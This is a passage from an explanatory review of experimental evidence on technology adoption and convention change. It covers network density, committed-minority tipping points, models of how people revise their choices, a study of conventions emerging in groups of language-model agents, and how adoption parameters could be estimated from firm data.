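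These large differences in payoff had little effect on overall adoption, while network density had a large effect. When half the players had three neighbours, more than 90% of players adopted in every round. When only a quarter had three neighbours, adoption was roughly 50 to 70%, and those players adopted much more often than players with two. Adoption in the dense networks was already so high that a better payoff could hardly raise it, so the lack of a payoff effect is more informative in the sparse networks.

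Different payoffs explain why this result differs from the earlier one, in which a better technology can spread more easily when firms have few partners. In the earlier model, which is closer to the case of a firm replacing its only file format, extra partners on the old technology discourage a firm from switching. This experiment is closer to the case of a firm buying a video-conferencing system. Non-adopting neighbours do not reduce an adopter's payoff, and every extra neighbour is another chance to recover a fixed cost.

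For a market to switch standards, some firm must also move first. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2016), Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin tested Farrell and Saloner's model of firms with private valuations. Participants followed others much as the theory predicts but were more reluctant to lead than it predicts. Markets may therefore keep an old standard slightly more often than the theory implies, even when other firms would have followed a leader.

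### How large a minority can tip a group?

Waiting for accidental adopters can take a very long time, so some experimenters introduce adopters on purpose. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had ten online groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a picture. Once a name had become the convention, confederates began to use a different one and kept using it. They overturned the convention when they made up about 25% or more of the group, and failed when they made up less.

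The two names were equally good, so the tipping share in the simple matching game is 50%. The 25% is a different quantity, because the committed minority only has to bring over enough of the others for the rest to follow. How many it needs depends on how noisily the others respond. Calculating this for a large population under the logit rule gives:

| Error rate (η) | Payoff gain (g) | Committed minority needed |
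|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 0 | 25% |
| 1% | 0 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 12% |

The 25% figure therefore does not apply to all markets, because a technology needs fewer committed users when it is better or when its potential adopters experiment more.

*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) used no confederates. The participants' own preferences gradually moved away from the established choice, but anyone who left it early paid a penalty for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the old choice. Many groups kept it after it had become harmful, even when participants could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping participants see that others would also benefit from a change enabled most groups to switch.

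This is probably the best laboratory support for lock-in. The contrast with the four-player markets that escaped lock-in also fits Farrell and Saloner's argument about firms that are unsure of each other.

### Groups of language-model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar naming game with groups of 24 to 200 agents based on language models. Agents met in pairs, gained points if they chose the same name and lost points otherwise, and remembered only their recent encounters. The groups reached shared conventions without central direction. Committed minorities could overturn these conventions, but the size of the minority needed varied greatly between models and depended on which name was already in place, so no single tipping threshold applies to these agents either.

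All the names had the same payoff, so in a matching game with identical players each should win equally often over many runs. Some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference between them before interacting. The bias came from how agents responded to successes and failures with particular names. A technology that wins in market after market therefore doesn't necessarily have a higher payoff, although these results don't show whether firms have a similar bias.

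### How do people revise their choices?

Copying, best response and logit choice lead to different long-run predictions, so it matters which is closest to what people do. Oprea and colleagues found that players were more likely to make the more profitable choice when the difference in payoffs was larger. About 60% did so in the single population, where H and L soon paid almost the same. With two populations, the share rose to around 80% as one group moved towards H and the other towards L, which widened the difference. Most players also specialised in one option instead of switching between them in the predicted proportions, so the mixture came largely from different players making different choices, as the models assume.

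*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found the same pattern in a matching game on networks. About 96% of decisions were best responses to the current situation, and players deviated less often when deviating would lose them more payoff. This favours the logit rule over a fixed error probability. It also supports Kreindler and Young's theory of fast diffusion and is evidence against predictions based only on counting mistakes.

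People also stick to what they did before and follow trends. *Effect of Network Structure and Committed Minority Placement in Promoting Social Diffusion* (Gao, Zino and Ye, 2024) uses a model that earlier researchers fitted to a series of group experiments. It adds two terms to noisy best response, one rewarding people for keeping their current choice and the other for choosing whatever has recently become more popular. The model reproduces the usual S-shaped adoption curve. Inertia causes a long delay before adoption takes off, and trend-seeking makes the later change abrupt.

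Inertia works much like the switching costs discussed earlier. Trend-seeking has no counterpart in the replicator equation or the logit rule, where only current shares matter. With trend-seeking, a market at 30% adoption and rising can behave differently from one at 30% and falling, so there is no single tipping share. When Gao and colleagues simulated the fitted model on networks, clustering made a takeover more likely but usually slower.

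There is less evidence for pure copying. In the continuous-time experiments above, players could see the payoff table and the overall shares, so they didn't need to copy anyone. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured copying directly in a social dilemma on a grid. They found that people changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also suggests this. Both results cast doubt on the rare-mutation shortcut for technology adoption.

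### What would it take to measure α, r and β?

None of these studies estimates the market-sharing factor, the benefit ratio or the imitation strength from firms' data. The modem study comes closest, but its two technologies were equally good (r = 1). In that case the adoption game predicts that half the firms use each technology whatever the value of α, so α cannot be estimated from the market shares.

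If the technologies differ and cost the same, one can turn the formula for H's market share, s, around:

α = (s(1 + r) − r) / (s(1 + r) − 1).

With r = 1.5 and s = 80%, the formula gives the correct value, α = 0.5. But when the technologies are close in value, small errors in the shares cause large errors in α. At r = 1.1, a share of 55% implies α = 0.35 and a share of 60% implies α = 0.62. The formula also assumes that the market has settled and that no firm makes mistakes, and the experiments give reason to doubt both assumptions.

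A more reliable method would be to compare firms' earnings directly. To find α, a researcher could divide firms' earnings in local markets where their rival has the same technology by their earnings in similar markets where the rival has the other one. This would require data on earnings before the cost of the technology, and a factor that influenced rivals' choices without otherwise affecting those earnings, as overlapping territories did for modems. To find r, the researcher could divide an H-firm's earnings by an L-firm's when each faces a rival with the other technology.

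Imitation strength is harder to estimate, because β depends on the unit of profit. A value of 0.1 per dollar describes the same behaviour as 100 per thousand dollars, so researchers must convert the stakes before applying a laboratory estimate to firms. They would also need to know which rivals a firm observed, what those rivals earned and whether the firm then copied them. Two firms may adopt the same technology because both responded to the same price cut or sales campaign, which would look like copying in the data.

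Prior agreements have even less evidence behind them, because no player in these experiments could pay another to take the worse option. A laboratory test of such agreements would be simple to run with the payoffs of the b_H = 3 and b_H = 6 markets, since the models give exact limits on the arrangement cost and the penalty. The test could also let players withhold the compensation.
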